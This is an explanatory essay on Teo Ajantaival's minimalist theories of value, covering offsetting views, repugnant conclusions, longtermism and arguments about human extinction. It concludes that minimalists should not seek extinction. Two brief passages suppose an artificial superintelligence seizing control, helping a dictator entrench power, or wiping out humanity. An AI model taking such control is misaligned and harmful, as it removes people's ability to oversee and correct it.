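# Teo Ajantaival on minimalist views of value, s-risks and the long-term future

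## What minimalist views of value are, and which one Ajantaival holds

Teo Ajantaival writes on ethics and on axiology, the study of what makes one outcome better or worse than another. He focuses on a family of theories he calls minimalist, which hold that one outcome is better than another only if it contains less of what is bad, such as suffering. He published six essays on these views between 2021 and 2023, collected them in July 2024 as the book *Minimalist Axiologies*, and in March 2025 added an essay on reducing the risk of astronomical suffering.

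He wrote the book's essays for the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a nonprofit research organisation. An older CRS staff list describes him as a researcher with psychology degrees from the University of Helsinki. He no longer seems to work there. CRS's current *Team* page, which is recent enough to mention a 2026 book by his editor Magnus Vinding, does not list him. His profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where he also posted the essays, describes his work on suffering-focused ethics in the past tense. Neither page gives a departure date, and CRS's introduction to the essays, *Minimalist Axiologies Series*, still calls him a "CRS researcher".

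This value theory has practical stakes for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in what we do now. It also bears on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Longtermism alone doesn't settle what would make the far future go well. Someone who thinks each happy life adds value has a reason to want a great many of them, while someone who holds a minimalist view will look first at how much suffering the future might contain.

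### Offsetting views and the rollercoaster life

Most familiar theories of wellbeing subtract bads from goods. Hedonists typically take wellbeing to be pleasure minus pain. Preference theorists may subtract frustrated preferences from satisfied ones, and objective-list theorists may weigh goods such as knowledge and achievement against a list of bads. These goods and bads have independent, or intrinsic, value, which means they count in themselves, whatever their effects. In *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, Ajantaival (2023) calls these theories "good minus bad" or offsetting views because they share the premise that enough independent goods can always counterbalance any independent bads, at least within the same life.

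Suppose G is the sum of the independent goods in a life and B is the sum of its independent bads. On the simplest offsetting view, the life's score is G − B. On the simplest minimalist view, its score is −B, so the best possible score is zero, which any life without independent bads reaches.

Suppose a life contains 900 units of unbearable agony and 1,000 units of pleasure that relieves no one's distress (Ajantaival calls such things "non-relieving goods"). Ajantaival calls this the rollercoaster life. On the offsetting view it scores +100, which ranks it above a completely untroubled life without such pleasures. On the minimalist view it scores −900. The offsetting premise implies that, however long the agony lasts and however pleasant the untroubled life is, adding enough pleasure would make the rollercoaster life the better of the two.

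Giving agony extra weight does not get rid of the case. In a forum discussion, Ajantaival pointed out that one can describe another life whose pleasures barely outweigh its agony after the adjustment. He seems to be bothered that a person does not agree to the exchange during the moments of unbearable agony, even if they accept it beforehand or approve of it afterwards.

The rollercoaster life is a reason to reject unlimited offsetting, but it doesn't establish minimalism. On a lexical view, some bads take priority over any amount of lesser ones, and a person could hold that no pleasure makes up for torture while still thinking that a good evening with friends makes up for a headache. Minimalism makes the further claim that there are no independent goods, which requires other arguments.

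One argument concerns the burden of proof. Everyone accepts that a severe bad can outweigh a mild one, as when doctors in triage treat the worst injuries first. Offsetting views make a separate claim, that a bad can be cancelled by creating something good elsewhere that nobody needed. Ajantaival finds no comprehensive defence of this claim in the major defences of those views. He finds instead thought experiments meant to make the alternatives look implausible, and he thinks these often bring in practical intuitions that the cases should exclude.

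Another argument is introspective. Ajantaival reports that many people, when they look closely at their pleasures, find no quality in them that is the opposite of suffering in the way that plus is the opposite of minus. The rest of us might think otherwise, he argues, because we are used to number lines and project them onto our experience, and because we easily mistake relief from boredom or discomfort for a rise above neutral. He adds that we rarely if ever reach a completely undisturbed state while awake, so there is nearly always some discomfort for a pleasure to remove.

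The introspective argument looks like the weaker of the two. People who find something positive in joy have the same kind of evidence, and the claim that they are really feeling relief explains away their reports only if there is already some reason to distrust them. Ajantaival also appeals to simplicity, since a theory with one dimension of experience assumes less than one with two opposed dimensions. That counts in its favour if the simpler theory covers all experiences, which is the point in dispute. Together, the arguments make minimalism a serious candidate and shift some of the burden of justification to its rivals.

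### What different minimalists count as bad

Minimalists disagree a good deal about which things are bad. They divide mainly over whether anything outside a being's experience can directly affect its wellbeing, which experientialists deny.

Some experientialist versions go back to Epicurus. They rest on a distinction between kinetic pleasure, the active removal of a pain or filling of a lack (such as drinking when thirsty), and static pleasure, the contentment left when no pain remains (such as no longer being thirsty). On this account, no pleasure is higher than the complete absence of pain, so maximising pleasure and minimising pain are the same goal. Buddhist versions are similar. The philosopher Daniel Breyer reads the Pāli tradition as equating wellbeing with the cessation of *dukkha*, which covers suffering, unease and dissatisfaction.

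Tranquilism, which Lukas Gloor developed from both traditions, treats craving as the central bad. A craving, in Gloor's sense, is a visceral need to change something about one's present experience. On this view, pain without a craving for it to end is not bad in itself, and a state without pleasure is perfectly fine if the person wants nothing to be different. Deep meditation, absorption in a task and dreamless sleep all count as optimal. Ajantaival calls this an "inside view" of wellbeing. An offsetting hedonist takes an outside view, on which a contented person would be better off with more pleasure even if they had no desire for it.

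The meditator Roger Thisdell goes further and says that every experience involves some unpleasant "contraction", which disappears completely only when experience stops. If he is right, no conscious moment is quite at zero.

Other minimalists think value can also depend on things outside experience. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defends antifrustrationism, on which a frustrated preference is bad and a satisfied one is merely not bad. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he writes. Peter Singer once said similarly that creating an unsatisfied preference is like entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. Fehige's preferences need not be conscious, because what counts is the attitude a person would have towards something if they fully represented it to themselves. Johann Frick's work on procreation has a similar structure but concerns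 interests. Frick argues that we have reason to satisfy the interests of those who exist, but no reason to create new interests in order to satisfy them.

Minimalist views can also take an objective-list form, which can keep nearly all of the usual list by counting the lack of each item as bad. Vinding gives the example of autonomy. The usual theory holds that autonomy raises a life above neutral, while the minimalist version holds that a lack of autonomy brings a life below an unproblematic level and that full autonomy at most restores it to that level. The list of bads can also include ignorance, exploitation, ruined projects and premature death, and a hybrid theory can combine these with suffering and frustrated preferences.

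The division matters most for death. If only experience counts, a painless death is not bad for the person who dies, because no bad experience follows. Fehige can say that it frustrates a preference to go on living, and an objective-list minimalist can call it a harm outright.

### Ajantaival's own position

Ajantaival (2024) defends minimalist views in general but holds one in particular. In the preface, he calls the book an introduction to minimalist views and says that it offers no novel theory of wellbeing or value. He then states his own view, which is consequentialist (the rightness of acts depends on their outcomes) and welfarist (outcomes matter through the wellbeing of sentient beings). It focuses on experience and gives priority to preventing unbearable suffering.

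The preface does not specify how strong that priority is. In a 2021 forum exchange, Ajantaival said he was interested in defending a lexical version, in which extreme suffering takes precedence over any amount of mild suffering. He also said he had once felt drawn to classical utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise happiness minus suffering, until he became too troubled by the idea that one being's bliss could make up for another's agony.

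Ajantaival's own view tends to focus on severe bads such as torture-level suffering. On this view, extending a life is good if its total future effects reduce the amount of such suffering, and may be bad if they increase it. He adds that healthcare and norms of saving lives are worth protecting even where the effects of a particular life look negative, because eroding them would itself do harm. He accepts that experientialist minimalists agree with Epicurus that death is not bad for the person who dies.

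Several of the more comforting minimalist replies, such as the claim that early death wrongs a person by frustrating a deep preference, rely on Fehige's view or on objective-list theories. Ajantaival cannot use them because his minimalism is experience-focused. His case against cutting lives short and his account of why a life can be worth living both have to rest on the effects on others and on shared norms.

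People used to call minimalist theories of value "purely negative" or "purely suffering-focused". When a reader proposed "minimizing" instead, Ajantaival answered that it might sound too closely tied to consequentialism, whereas a virtue ethicist or a care ethicist can also hold a minimalist theory of value. "Minimalist" also suggests that the theory makes fewer assumptions. The label does not cover everyone who gives priority to suffering, since some of them believe in independent goods but rank them lower.

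### What a life contains and what it does

In *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, Ajantaival (2021) argues that minimalist views, on which no life can score above zero, rule out a life worth living only when that life is considered in complete isolation. He separates what a life contains, meaning the wellbeing of the person living it, from the roles it plays for other beings. Minimalists can assign positive value only to the roles. Ajantaival calls this relational value, which is the value something has because it reduces bads elsewhere. This is the same as instrumental value, but he avoids that term because "merely instrumental" makes the value sound small.

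If a doctor's own life includes 50 units of suffering and the doctor's work prevents 500 units in other people, the world contains 450 fewer units than it would without the doctor. A life's contents and roles are measured in the same unit, so its roles can far outweigh its contents. To consider contents alone, Ajantaival imagines a sealed black box that affects nothing outside itself. On a minimalist view, the box cannot have positive value, whatever it contains.

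Philosophers usually compare lives "all else equal", which in effect treats every life as isolated from all others. Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö object to Fehige's theory on this assumption, because it ranks one year with every preference satisfied above a hundred years with every preference satisfied but one. Ajantaival accepts the ranking for isolated lives but denies that it carries over to real ones, because the person who lives a century can do far more for others. He also doubts that the ranking is so strange once we remember that the extra ninety-nine years would affect nobody else.

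The difference may be hard to notice in everyday life. Health, friendship and curiosity help people to solve more problems than they cause, and Ajantaival thinks it makes sense to treat them as simply valuable until they conflict. He concedes that it would be a suspicious coincidence if everything we cherish turned out to be useful for reducing suffering. He thinks the larger disagreements are about humanity's priorities, such as whether to expand into space or to steer away from the worst outcomes first.

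A critic in the forum discussion of this essay found the relational account neither emotionally satisfying nor credible. The critic imagined a community with rich relationships, in which every member can truthfully say "without me, the others would be worse off". Each life is then worth living in the relational sense, yet the community still ranks below nothing at all, because the members' good works only reduce one another's troubles and some troubles remain. The critic added that virtually everyone's stated and revealed preferences go against a theory that rules out such trade-offs, and that considering goods in isolation is a fair way to find out what a theory implies.

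Ajantaival replied by asking whether people still have the intuition that happiness is better than nothing when they really picture lives cut off from everyone else. He also argued that a community affects farmed animals, wild animals and beings in the distant future, and that these effects might match or exceed the value we ordinarily see in its members' lives. On the objection that the theory is dispiriting, he noted that minimalists need not see every possible happy life that never comes to exist as a tragedy, and he doubted that such feelings should decide the matter. On preferences, he cited a small online survey in which more than 40 percent of respondents refused one minute of extreme suffering in return for any number of added happy years.

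The survey isn't enough to support his view, because refusing that bargain fits a lexical view just as well. Someone who refuses it may still think that happiness is good in itself and makes up for ordinary pains. The appeal to wider effects is stronger, but it doesn't answer the critic's theoretical point. Ajantaival's theory still implies that a self-contained community with any suffering in it is worse than no community at all. For actual communities, the answer depends on whether they prevent more suffering among outsiders than they cause, and a community that eats factory-farmed meat may well cause more than it prevents.

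## Why a larger future population is not a goal in itself

The best-known case for wanting a vast future population starts from the unused energy that stars now give off. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people an advanced civilisation could support with it. If the Virgo Supercluster (the group of galaxies that includes ours) has 10 trillion stars, and an average star could support 10 billion people, each second of delay in settling it means the loss of more than 10 trillion possible human lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

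Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for this cost of delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, writers who cite it in support of longtermism usually mean the cost of never expanding at all, or of expanding badly. The argument has four premises:

1. Our descendants could settle much of the reachable universe and live there in enormous numbers.
2. Their lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since most people think it true of lives today.
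3. Each added life worth living makes the outcome better in itself.
4. That added value does not shrink much because many other people exist, or because the life lies far in the future.

Bostrom concludes that being careful matters more than settling space quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and we could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He estimates that cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He therefore advises utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!", meaning the risk of extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of potential.

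Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, quantify a similar argument. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, and their most cautious one is 100 trillion. Even on the cautious estimate, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. For comparison, they estimate that saving one life with malaria nets costs about $4,000.

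Minimalists reject the third premise. They can grant that people in the far future would be healthy, free and glad to be alive, and still deny that creating such people for their own sake improves anything. Bostrom points out that the argument also works for those who value noble character or meaningful relationships instead of pleasure. It doesn't work for minimalists, because they deny that any such good has independent value. They also object to the phrase "saving a million lives". A malaria net protects a child who already exists, but most of the million will exist only if humanity survives, and nobody is deprived if they never exist.

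A small population isn't a minimalist goal in itself either. More people may solve more problems or cause more of them, so the value of population size is relational and varies from case to case.

### What is left of longtermism

Rejecting the third premise removes one reason to care about the far future, but minimalists still count the suffering of people who do not yet exist, and a future large enough for 10²⁴ happy beings could also contain a great many miserable ones.

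Part of Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism does not depend on making the future population larger. They define a persistent state as one that the world, once in it, should be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. If the world could still settle into either of two such states, and one is better, then changing the odds has effects that do not fade. Extinction is one persistent state, but civilisation continues in others they discuss. For example, artificial superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain, might seize control or help a dictator entrench a regime. The future population could be huge either way, so the choice is about how well those lives go. They add that this part of their case holds even if the continuation of civilisation would be bad in expectation.

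A minimalist can accept this part if "better" means "less bad". Suppose, for illustration, that 100 trillion beings will live whatever we do. In one lasting state, one in a hundred of them suffers unbearably, and in the other, one in ten thousand does. Shifting the odds towards the second state by a thousandth of a percentage point spares about 10 million beings from unbearable suffering in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety do not apply here, because they measure the loss from a catastrophe by total welfare, including the happy lives it would rule out. A minimalist would also see no gain in making an already untroubled future ecstatic.

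Ajantaival thinks space expansion is one of the large-scale issues on which minimalists may differ most from other consequentialists. He warns that many ways of expanding into space could vastly increase total suffering, depending on the values of those who do it.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Premise three also creates a problem in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that if adding good lives adds value, then for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

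One argument for the Repugnant Conclusion starts with a million people at a welfare level of +100 and adds another million, living elsewhere, at +50. Nobody is worse off and the new lives are worth living, so this seems no worse. The next step brings everyone to +80, which raises both total and average welfare. By this reasoning, two million people at +80 are better than one million at +100, and repeating the steps leads to an immense population with welfare just above zero.

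Minimalists reject the first addition if the lives at +50 contain any troubles, because it creates troubles that nobody needed. If the added people never suffer, which is how Parfit first described lives barely worth living, minimalists don't find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, but they don't see the larger population as an improvement either. Average utilitarians, who rank populations by average welfare, also avoid the conclusion, but their view has the odd result that adding hellish lives can be an improvement if everyone else's life is even worse.

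Many philosophers no longer reject a theory just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists agree that a theory can imply it and still be adequate. Some of them distrust the intuition against it because people are bad at grasping very large numbers and adding up many small values.

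The *Very* Repugnant Conclusion adds terrible suffering to the larger population. Gustaf Arrhenius named it in 2003, though Christoph Fehige had described the case in 1998. Suppose World 1 has a million untroubled lives at +100, and World 2 has ten million lives at −1,000 and a hundred billion lives at +1. World 1 totals 10⁸ and World 2 totals −10¹⁰ + 10¹¹, or 9×10¹⁰, so World 2 is 900 times better by simple addition. A minimalist prefers World 1 because it contains nothing bad, and no number of extra lives at +1 would change that.

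World 2 may be even worse than it looks, because each life at +1 could be a rollercoaster life, with 1,000 units of agony and 1,001 of pleasure. In that case, all hundred billion of the "good" lives would contain agony too.

### Does every theory have a repugnant conclusion?

Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every plausible theory has implications like these, so they cannot count against any theory in particular. Their argument includes people whom the choice does not affect, such as the dead. Suppose ten such people have lives at −10, and we can add either ten people at +9 or ten thousand people at a millionth of a unit above zero. The first option brings the average to −0.5 and the second to about −0.01. Average utilitarians should therefore choose the ten thousand barely positive lives, although their theory was supposed to avoid such choices.

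The *extended* Very Repugnant Conclusion goes further by letting the tiny benefits go to people who exist anyway. According to this conclusion, for any number of wonderful lives, any number of terrible lives and any benefit, however small, there is some situation in which it is better to create the terrible lives and give enough people that benefit, once each, than to create the wonderful lives. Spears and Budolfson find that every theory they know of in population economics implies this.

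It isn't obvious that minimalism implies a repugnant conclusion, since the definition involves lives above zero and minimalists deny that there are any. A commenter raised this in the forum thread *Guillaume_Chauvat comments on Spears & Budolfson, ‘Repugnant conclusions’*. A co-author of the paper replied that the broader result still covers a utilitarian who adds up only the lives below zero. As stated in the paper, the result doesn't quite cover this view, because the proof assumes that a gain to anyone improves the outcome, and this utilitarian ignores gains above zero.

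Ajantaival (2022) accepts in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant* that minimalists can still reach a similar conclusion without the theorem. This conclusion affects Archimedean minimalists, who think that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. Suppose that a billion people each bear a mild burden of −1, and that adding a thousand hellish lives, each at −1,000, would somehow ease every burden to −0.99. The relief would total 10 million units and the new suffering one million, so an Archimedean minimalist should add the hellish lives.

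Critics raise a similar case in which the many people are almost perfectly happy. One population is a vast paradise where everyone has a blissful life with one slight bad in it, and the other is a small group of people in hell. If the paradise is big enough, its slight bads add up to more than all the bads in the hell, so the Archimedean minimalist has to prefer the hell.

Magnus Vinding replies to this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* (2021). He thinks the objection is a good reason to reject Archimedean minimalism, but argues that the usual wording makes the case look worse than it is. Critics often say that each blissful person suffers a pinprick. A pinprick amid great happiness might only take someone from +100 to +90, and a minimalist who cares about states that are bad overall would not count that. The objection works only if the pinprick takes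 people below zero, and then the paradise contains a vast number of moments of suffering.

Vinding then offers a corresponding case for Archimedean offsetting views, "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful". Everyone in a vast utopia has the greatest possible pleasure, +100, except for one brief moment at +99. We could raise that moment to +100 by adding a smaller population in hell. If the utopia has a trillion people, the gain is a trillion units, which on these views outweighs a hundred million lives at −1,000. Vinding finds this far worse than the minimalist case, because nobody in the utopia was suffering before the change.

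I would expect many readers to agree, but the two cases differ in more than the presence of suffering.

The minimalist gives up the whole paradise for a small hell, whereas in Vinding's case the utopia survives alongside a hell. Someone who thinks happiness has independent value will count the lost paradise as a further drawback.

### The lexical way out

Lexical minimalists avoid both Archimedean results. They compare outcomes first by how much unbearable suffering each contains, and consider lesser suffering only to break ties. So preventing mild burdens, however many, could not justify a hellish life.

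This view leads to a different awkward conclusion. If there is a sharp breaking point at which suffering becomes unbearable, it is better to add any amount of barely bearable suffering than to let one more person pass that point, even briefly. Ajantaival therefore also considers a gradual version, with a range of intermediate suffering between the clearly bearable and the clearly unbearable. In this version, clearly unbearable suffering takes priority over clearly bearable suffering, but intermediate suffering does not.

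That makes the break less sharp, but the difficulty remains. If enough of a slightly milder pain could outweigh the next worse one at every step in the range, then enough bearable pain would outweigh unbearable pain. A lexical minimalist has to deny one of those steps or hold that some of the comparisons have no definite answer.

### The 2021 exchange

The critic who objected to relational value in the 2021 forum discussion also thought that Ajantaival had misread the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The critic argued that it repels people mainly because trivial goods add up to outweigh important things. Given a choice between a million great lives and a million terrible lives plus a quadrillion great ones, the critic thought many people could accept the second world. But they would balk if the quadrillion lives were only marginally good, no matter how many more were added. On this view, it is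 a mistake to argue that utilitarians who accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion would accept something "even worse" when the compensating lives are very happy, since most people would find that trade easier to accept.

Ajantaival answered that his main worry was the counterbalancing itself, whether the goods are small or large. A view that permits vast suffering for barely good lives will permit more of it for wonderful ones, and the astronomical-waste argument suggests that such trades could arise on an enormous scale. Another commenter agreed and found the second world horrible even if its happy lives were intensely happy.

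The critic seems right about the thought experiment. It combines hellish lives with trivial benefits, so we can't tell which of them causes a reader's horror. "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful" has the same flaw, because the gain from +99 to +100 is also trivial. A fairer test of minimalism would weigh great happiness for some against agony for others, and people's intuitions differ about that case.

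They also disagreed about whether anything like the Very Repugnant Conclusion could happen. The critic doubted that a real future would divide its happiness into such tiny portions. A third participant suggested that it might, if the most efficient way to produce pleasure were to create huge numbers of very simple minds, perhaps no bigger than an insect's. Ajantaival's argument did not depend on this, since he was worried about large trade-offs of any kind.

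The critic next objected that if minimalists may use thresholds to escape the pinprick case, utilitarians may use them too. Utilitarians could give trivial goods and bads a lower rank, so that great happiness could still make up for great suffering but many trivial pleasures could not. Ajantaival asked whether anyone had defended such a view and where its threshold for goods would lie. He argued that a threshold for suffering has a natural place, at the point where a person can no longer consent to it. He also thought most people would find it more plausible that some harms cannot be compensated for than that some goods can make up for any amount of harm.

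Ajantaival replied that a lexical view does not let trivial pains such as the pinprick outweigh a paradise, and that this choice is less likely to arise than trades of suffering for happiness. The critic objected that philosophers do not usually excuse a theory because its bad implications are unrealistic, and that many of the minimalist replies seem plausible only to people who are already minimalists. Ajantaival disagreed, saying that repeating the lexical minimalist's trade leaves less and less extreme suffering, while repeating the offsetting trade produces more and more. He thought common sense would prefer the first.

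Ajantaival cited a 2017 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, as evidence about common sense. More than 14,000 people responded, and their most popular aim for a future civilisation was "minimizing suffering", well ahead of "maximizing positive experiences". This suggests that many people give suffering priority. It doesn't show how many think happiness has no value of its own, because a person can choose one aim as the most important and still care about the other.

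In the small survey he cited, more than 40 percent of respondents refused a minute of extreme suffering, which suggests that a majority did not. The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, and were judging a trade within their own lives. Accepting agony for one's own later benefit is different from imposing it on someone else, so the survey provides little direct evidence about trade-offs across a population.

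### Are the minimalist conclusions the least repugnant?

Ajantaival answers the fairness objection more fully in his 2022 essay, which compares minimalist and offsetting views that add up value in the same way. He looks for three repugnant features: causing unbearable suffering to create unneeded pleasure for others, allowing rollercoaster lives, and causing unbearable suffering for trivial changes. The offsetting views have all three. Archimedean minimalism has only the last, and he argues that lexical minimalism avoids even that. He adds that offsetting views share the minimalist conclusions, since an Archimedean utilitarian would also create the thousand hellish lives to ease a billion mild burdens.

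Ajantaival leaves out a fourth possible feature, the failure to create happy lives. He says that to judge it properly, we should imagine lives that never affect anyone else and suppose that we will forget the choice as soon as we make it. He finds nothing repugnant in not creating such lives, but his critics do, so by leaving this feature out of his tally he has already assumed an answer to one of the main disputes.

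He also leaves the near-perfect paradise out of his comparison. An Archimedean utilitarian prefers the paradise to the small hell, because bliss puts each life far above zero despite its one bad moment. The Archimedean minimalist therefore faces a repugnant conclusion that the utilitarian does not.

The essay also omits a rival lexical view that still accepts independent goods. On this view, a happy life is worth creating when no unbearable suffering is at stake. The table compares this mixed view with the others.

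| Conclusion | Archimedean offsetting | Archimedean minimalist | Lexical minimalist | Mixed lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellish lives plus many barely good lives beat a small happy population | Yes | No | No | No |
| Create hell to make blissful people slightly happier | Yes | No | No | No |
| Create hell to ease many mild burdens | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prefer a small hell to a vast, near-perfect paradise | No | Yes | No | No |
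| Accept any amount of bearable suffering to prevent a little unbearable suffering | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The mixed view gives the same answers as lexical minimalism in every row. These cases therefore support giving priority to unbearable suffering, but give no reason to deny that happiness has value of its own.

The choice between those two views may matter little when judging the size of the future population. On the mixed view, a larger happy population is better only if the futures being compared contain equal amounts of unbearable suffering. Two plans for settling space would hardly ever lead to equal amounts, so someone with the mixed view would also choose between them by how much extreme suffering each was likely to bring.

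## What the views imply about human extinction

If no amount of happiness can make up for suffering, a world with nobody in it can seem attractive. Critics have raised this objection to suffering-focused theories since the 1950s. Ajantaival (2022) responds to them, and concedes a good deal, in an essay on cessation, meaning the instant and painless end of a whole world.

The essay covers only minimalist views that are both experientialist and consequentialist. Ajantaival accepts that on these views no world is better than an empty one, since a world without sentient beings contains no trouble. A populated world in which every life is completely untroubled would be equally good. But if a world's future contains anything bad, it would be better, all else equal, for that world to cease to exist.

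This holds even for a near-perfect paradise. Suppose a trillion people would live in bliss, except that one of them would feel slight discomfort for a moment. The minimalist scores this future just below zero and an empty world at zero, so on this view it would be better if the paradise ended before that moment.

### The reversal test

Ajantaival thinks two biases make this conclusion look worse than it is. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for the way things are now, and omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Both would bias people against pressing a button that ends a world.

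A reversal test checks for such biases by turning the choice around. Ajantaival gives the example of Bob, who opposes giving pain relief to patients who lack it. If Bob would also oppose taking it away once they had it, he is probably just attached to the status quo. For cessation, the test is whether we would create this same world, from this moment onwards, if there would otherwise be nothing. For a consequentialist, creating it and letting it continue have the same outcome. Ajantaival also asks us to imagine that we live outside this world and that each life in it is isolated, so nobody in it can help anyone else.

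The test makes the choice clearer, but it may not change many answers. Many people would gladly create the near-perfect paradise, and status quo bias can't explain that. Ajantaival suspects they are partly reacting to their own distress at the thought of a world ending, or to how "anti-life" the other answer would sound. The test also relies on the assumption that people who already exist have no special claim to go on living. Anyone who thinks ending a life is worse than not starting one will deny that the two choices are equivalent.

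It is more persuasive when applied to a world like ours. Many people who would never press a button to end the Earth might hesitate to create a second Earth with the same torture and starvation.

### Do offsetting views do better?

Offsetting views also favour cessation whenever a world's future holds more bad than good. Ajantaival argues that some of their other implications are worse. "Intense Bliss with Hellish Cessation" compares a peaceful world, whose inhabitants are content for ever but never feel positive pleasure, with a paradise of intense bliss that ends in hell. If the bliss adds a trillion units of value and the hell subtracts 900 billion, the second option totals +100 billion and the peaceful world zero. Simple addition therefore favours giving up the endless peace and accepting the hell.

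This case depends on giving contentment zero value. Many people who believe in independent goods would consider endless contentment a very great good, so they can prefer the peaceful world without becoming minimalists.

In another of his cases, humans can either settle space or leave it to an alien civilisation. In made-up numbers, human settlement would produce 50 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while alien settlement would produce 2,000 and 1,000. By simple addition, alien settlement is better, by 1,000 to 40. It would still be better if making way for the aliens meant human extinction that caused 500 units of suffering. A minimalist would want humans to survive and settle space, because that leads to the least suffering.

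Ajantaival also considers lives full of knowledge, achievement and friendship but without any pleasure or pain. All experientialist consequentialists, whether or not they believe in positive pleasure, have to say that ending such lives painlessly would be better than adding the slightest pain. So minimalists are not alone in facing odd conclusions about cessation, but they face them far more often. Minimalist views favour cessation for any world that contains suffering, while offsetting views favour it only when the bads at least match the goods.

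The mixed lexical view, on which happiness can make up for mild discomfort but never for unbearable suffering, handles the two paradises better than either of the other views. Someone who holds it would keep the near-perfect paradise and reject the one that ends in hell. But our world contains unbearable suffering, so this view also favours cessation here, all else equal.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, makes a similar comparison about acts of killing. R. N. Smart argued in 1958 that negative utilitarianism, which tells us only to minimise suffering, implies that anyone who could kill everyone painlessly should do it. Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism would also make it right to kill everyone if they could be replaced with beings whose total wellbeing was slightly greater, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without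 suffering.

He finds this worse than the negative utilitarian's conclusion. We already accept some killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but we don't accept killing people to make room for happier ones. His argument is a fair reply to classical utilitarians, but it doesn't work against someone who thinks killing is wrong whatever the results, since that person can reject both theories.

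### Painless killing and the victim's interest

In the forum discussion of Ajantaival's essay, a commenter asked whether experientialist minimalism implies that a painless murder is good for the victim, leaving aside its effects on others. The commenter gave the example of young children the Nazis shot, and found it repugnant to think that the killers had probably done the children a favour. Even if such murders are wrong under the theory because of their wider effects, it seems to imply that the children themselves were not wronged.

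Magnus Vinding replied that on these views a death is never good in itself and is at best less bad than the alternative, as when someone puts down a moose that a car has fatally injured. He also described a version of experientialism on which painful effort towards a goal is worse if the person never reaches it, so an early death could make a life worse as a whole. He then offered a comparable case against offsetting views, in which an evil group forces people into machines that give them immense bliss and then tortures them to death. If the bliss is great enough, an offsetting view implies that the group did its victims a favour.

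Another commenter imagined a passer-by who lets a child drown because an ordinary life would contain more suffering than the drowning, and called this reasoning "deranged". Vinding answered that minimalists would condemn the passer-by in any realistic case, because the child could go on to help others and everyone benefits from strong norms of rescue. He added that minimalists can accept a duty to help, and that classical utilitarianism would also favour letting an isolated child drown if the rest of the child's life would be slightly more bad than good.

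These replies don't remove the original problem for Ajantaival. Calling the death "less bad" still ranks it above the life the child would have had. He can't use the version of experientialism that Vinding described, because his essay assumes that the badness of an experience doesn't depend on the rest of the life. Vinding's comparisons show that offsetting views can have equally ugly results, but those results concern miserable lives or bizarre bargains. The minimalist result applies to practically everyone, since nearly every life has some suffering still to come.

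A third commenter thought the essay made simple questions look complicated. If the best possible score is zero and an empty universe scores zero, nothing can beat an empty universe, so the answer to the questions about empty worlds and cessation is "yes". Vinding objected that this is true only of the views the essay covers, and that an untroubled world would be just as good. Ajantaival agreed that the question about the empty world was simple, but said he mainly wanted to address the worries behind it. He admitted that he too feels uneasy about ending the near-perfect paradise, even in theory. The commenter was right about the logic, but left open whether that answer is a good enough reason to reject the theory.

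### Why minimalists should not seek extinction

Nobody has a cessation button, and Ajantaival argues that trying to empty the real world would probably increase suffering, partly because we don't know what would follow human extinction. It could leave more room for wild animals, many of which suffer badly, and remove the only species that might one day help them. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the end of humanity and the end of all life on Earth may differ in value for this reason.

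Even if all sentient life on Earth died out, it could evolve again. A later civilisation here, or an alien one, might then settle space and cause more suffering than we would. An artificial intelligence that wiped us out might also create vast numbers of sentient beings as it expanded. Knutsson also lists considerations on the other side, including that extinction would stop us from spreading suffering beyond Earth and that the planet might become uninhabitable before another civilisation could develop.

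Ajantaival adds that a civilisation able and willing to end all suffering on Earth might do more good by surviving, because it could also prevent suffering elsewhere. He thinks we may overlook this because of a common bias towards helping a larger share of a group, even when that helps fewer individuals. In an experiment by Bartels, people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920. Similarly, freeing one whole planet from suffering may seem more important than stopping suffering from spreading to many others.

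The danger of making things worse is easier to judge. Ajantaival compares an attack on humanity to a small group trying to shut down every factory farm by force. The group would most likely fail and turn more powerful groups against its cause. An attack on humanity would provoke far more hostility, and conflict between powerful groups makes s-risks more likely.

Minimalists also have more to gain from compromise, in which people with different values each get more of what they want by cooperating than by fighting. Ajantaival quotes an anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* from 2015, which points out that the gap between no future and a decent one is much smaller than the gap between a decent future and one that goes terribly wrong. Almost everyone would help prevent the terrible future but resist an attempt to end humanity. By making such an attempt, minimalists would give up a great deal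 of help for a fairly small gain.

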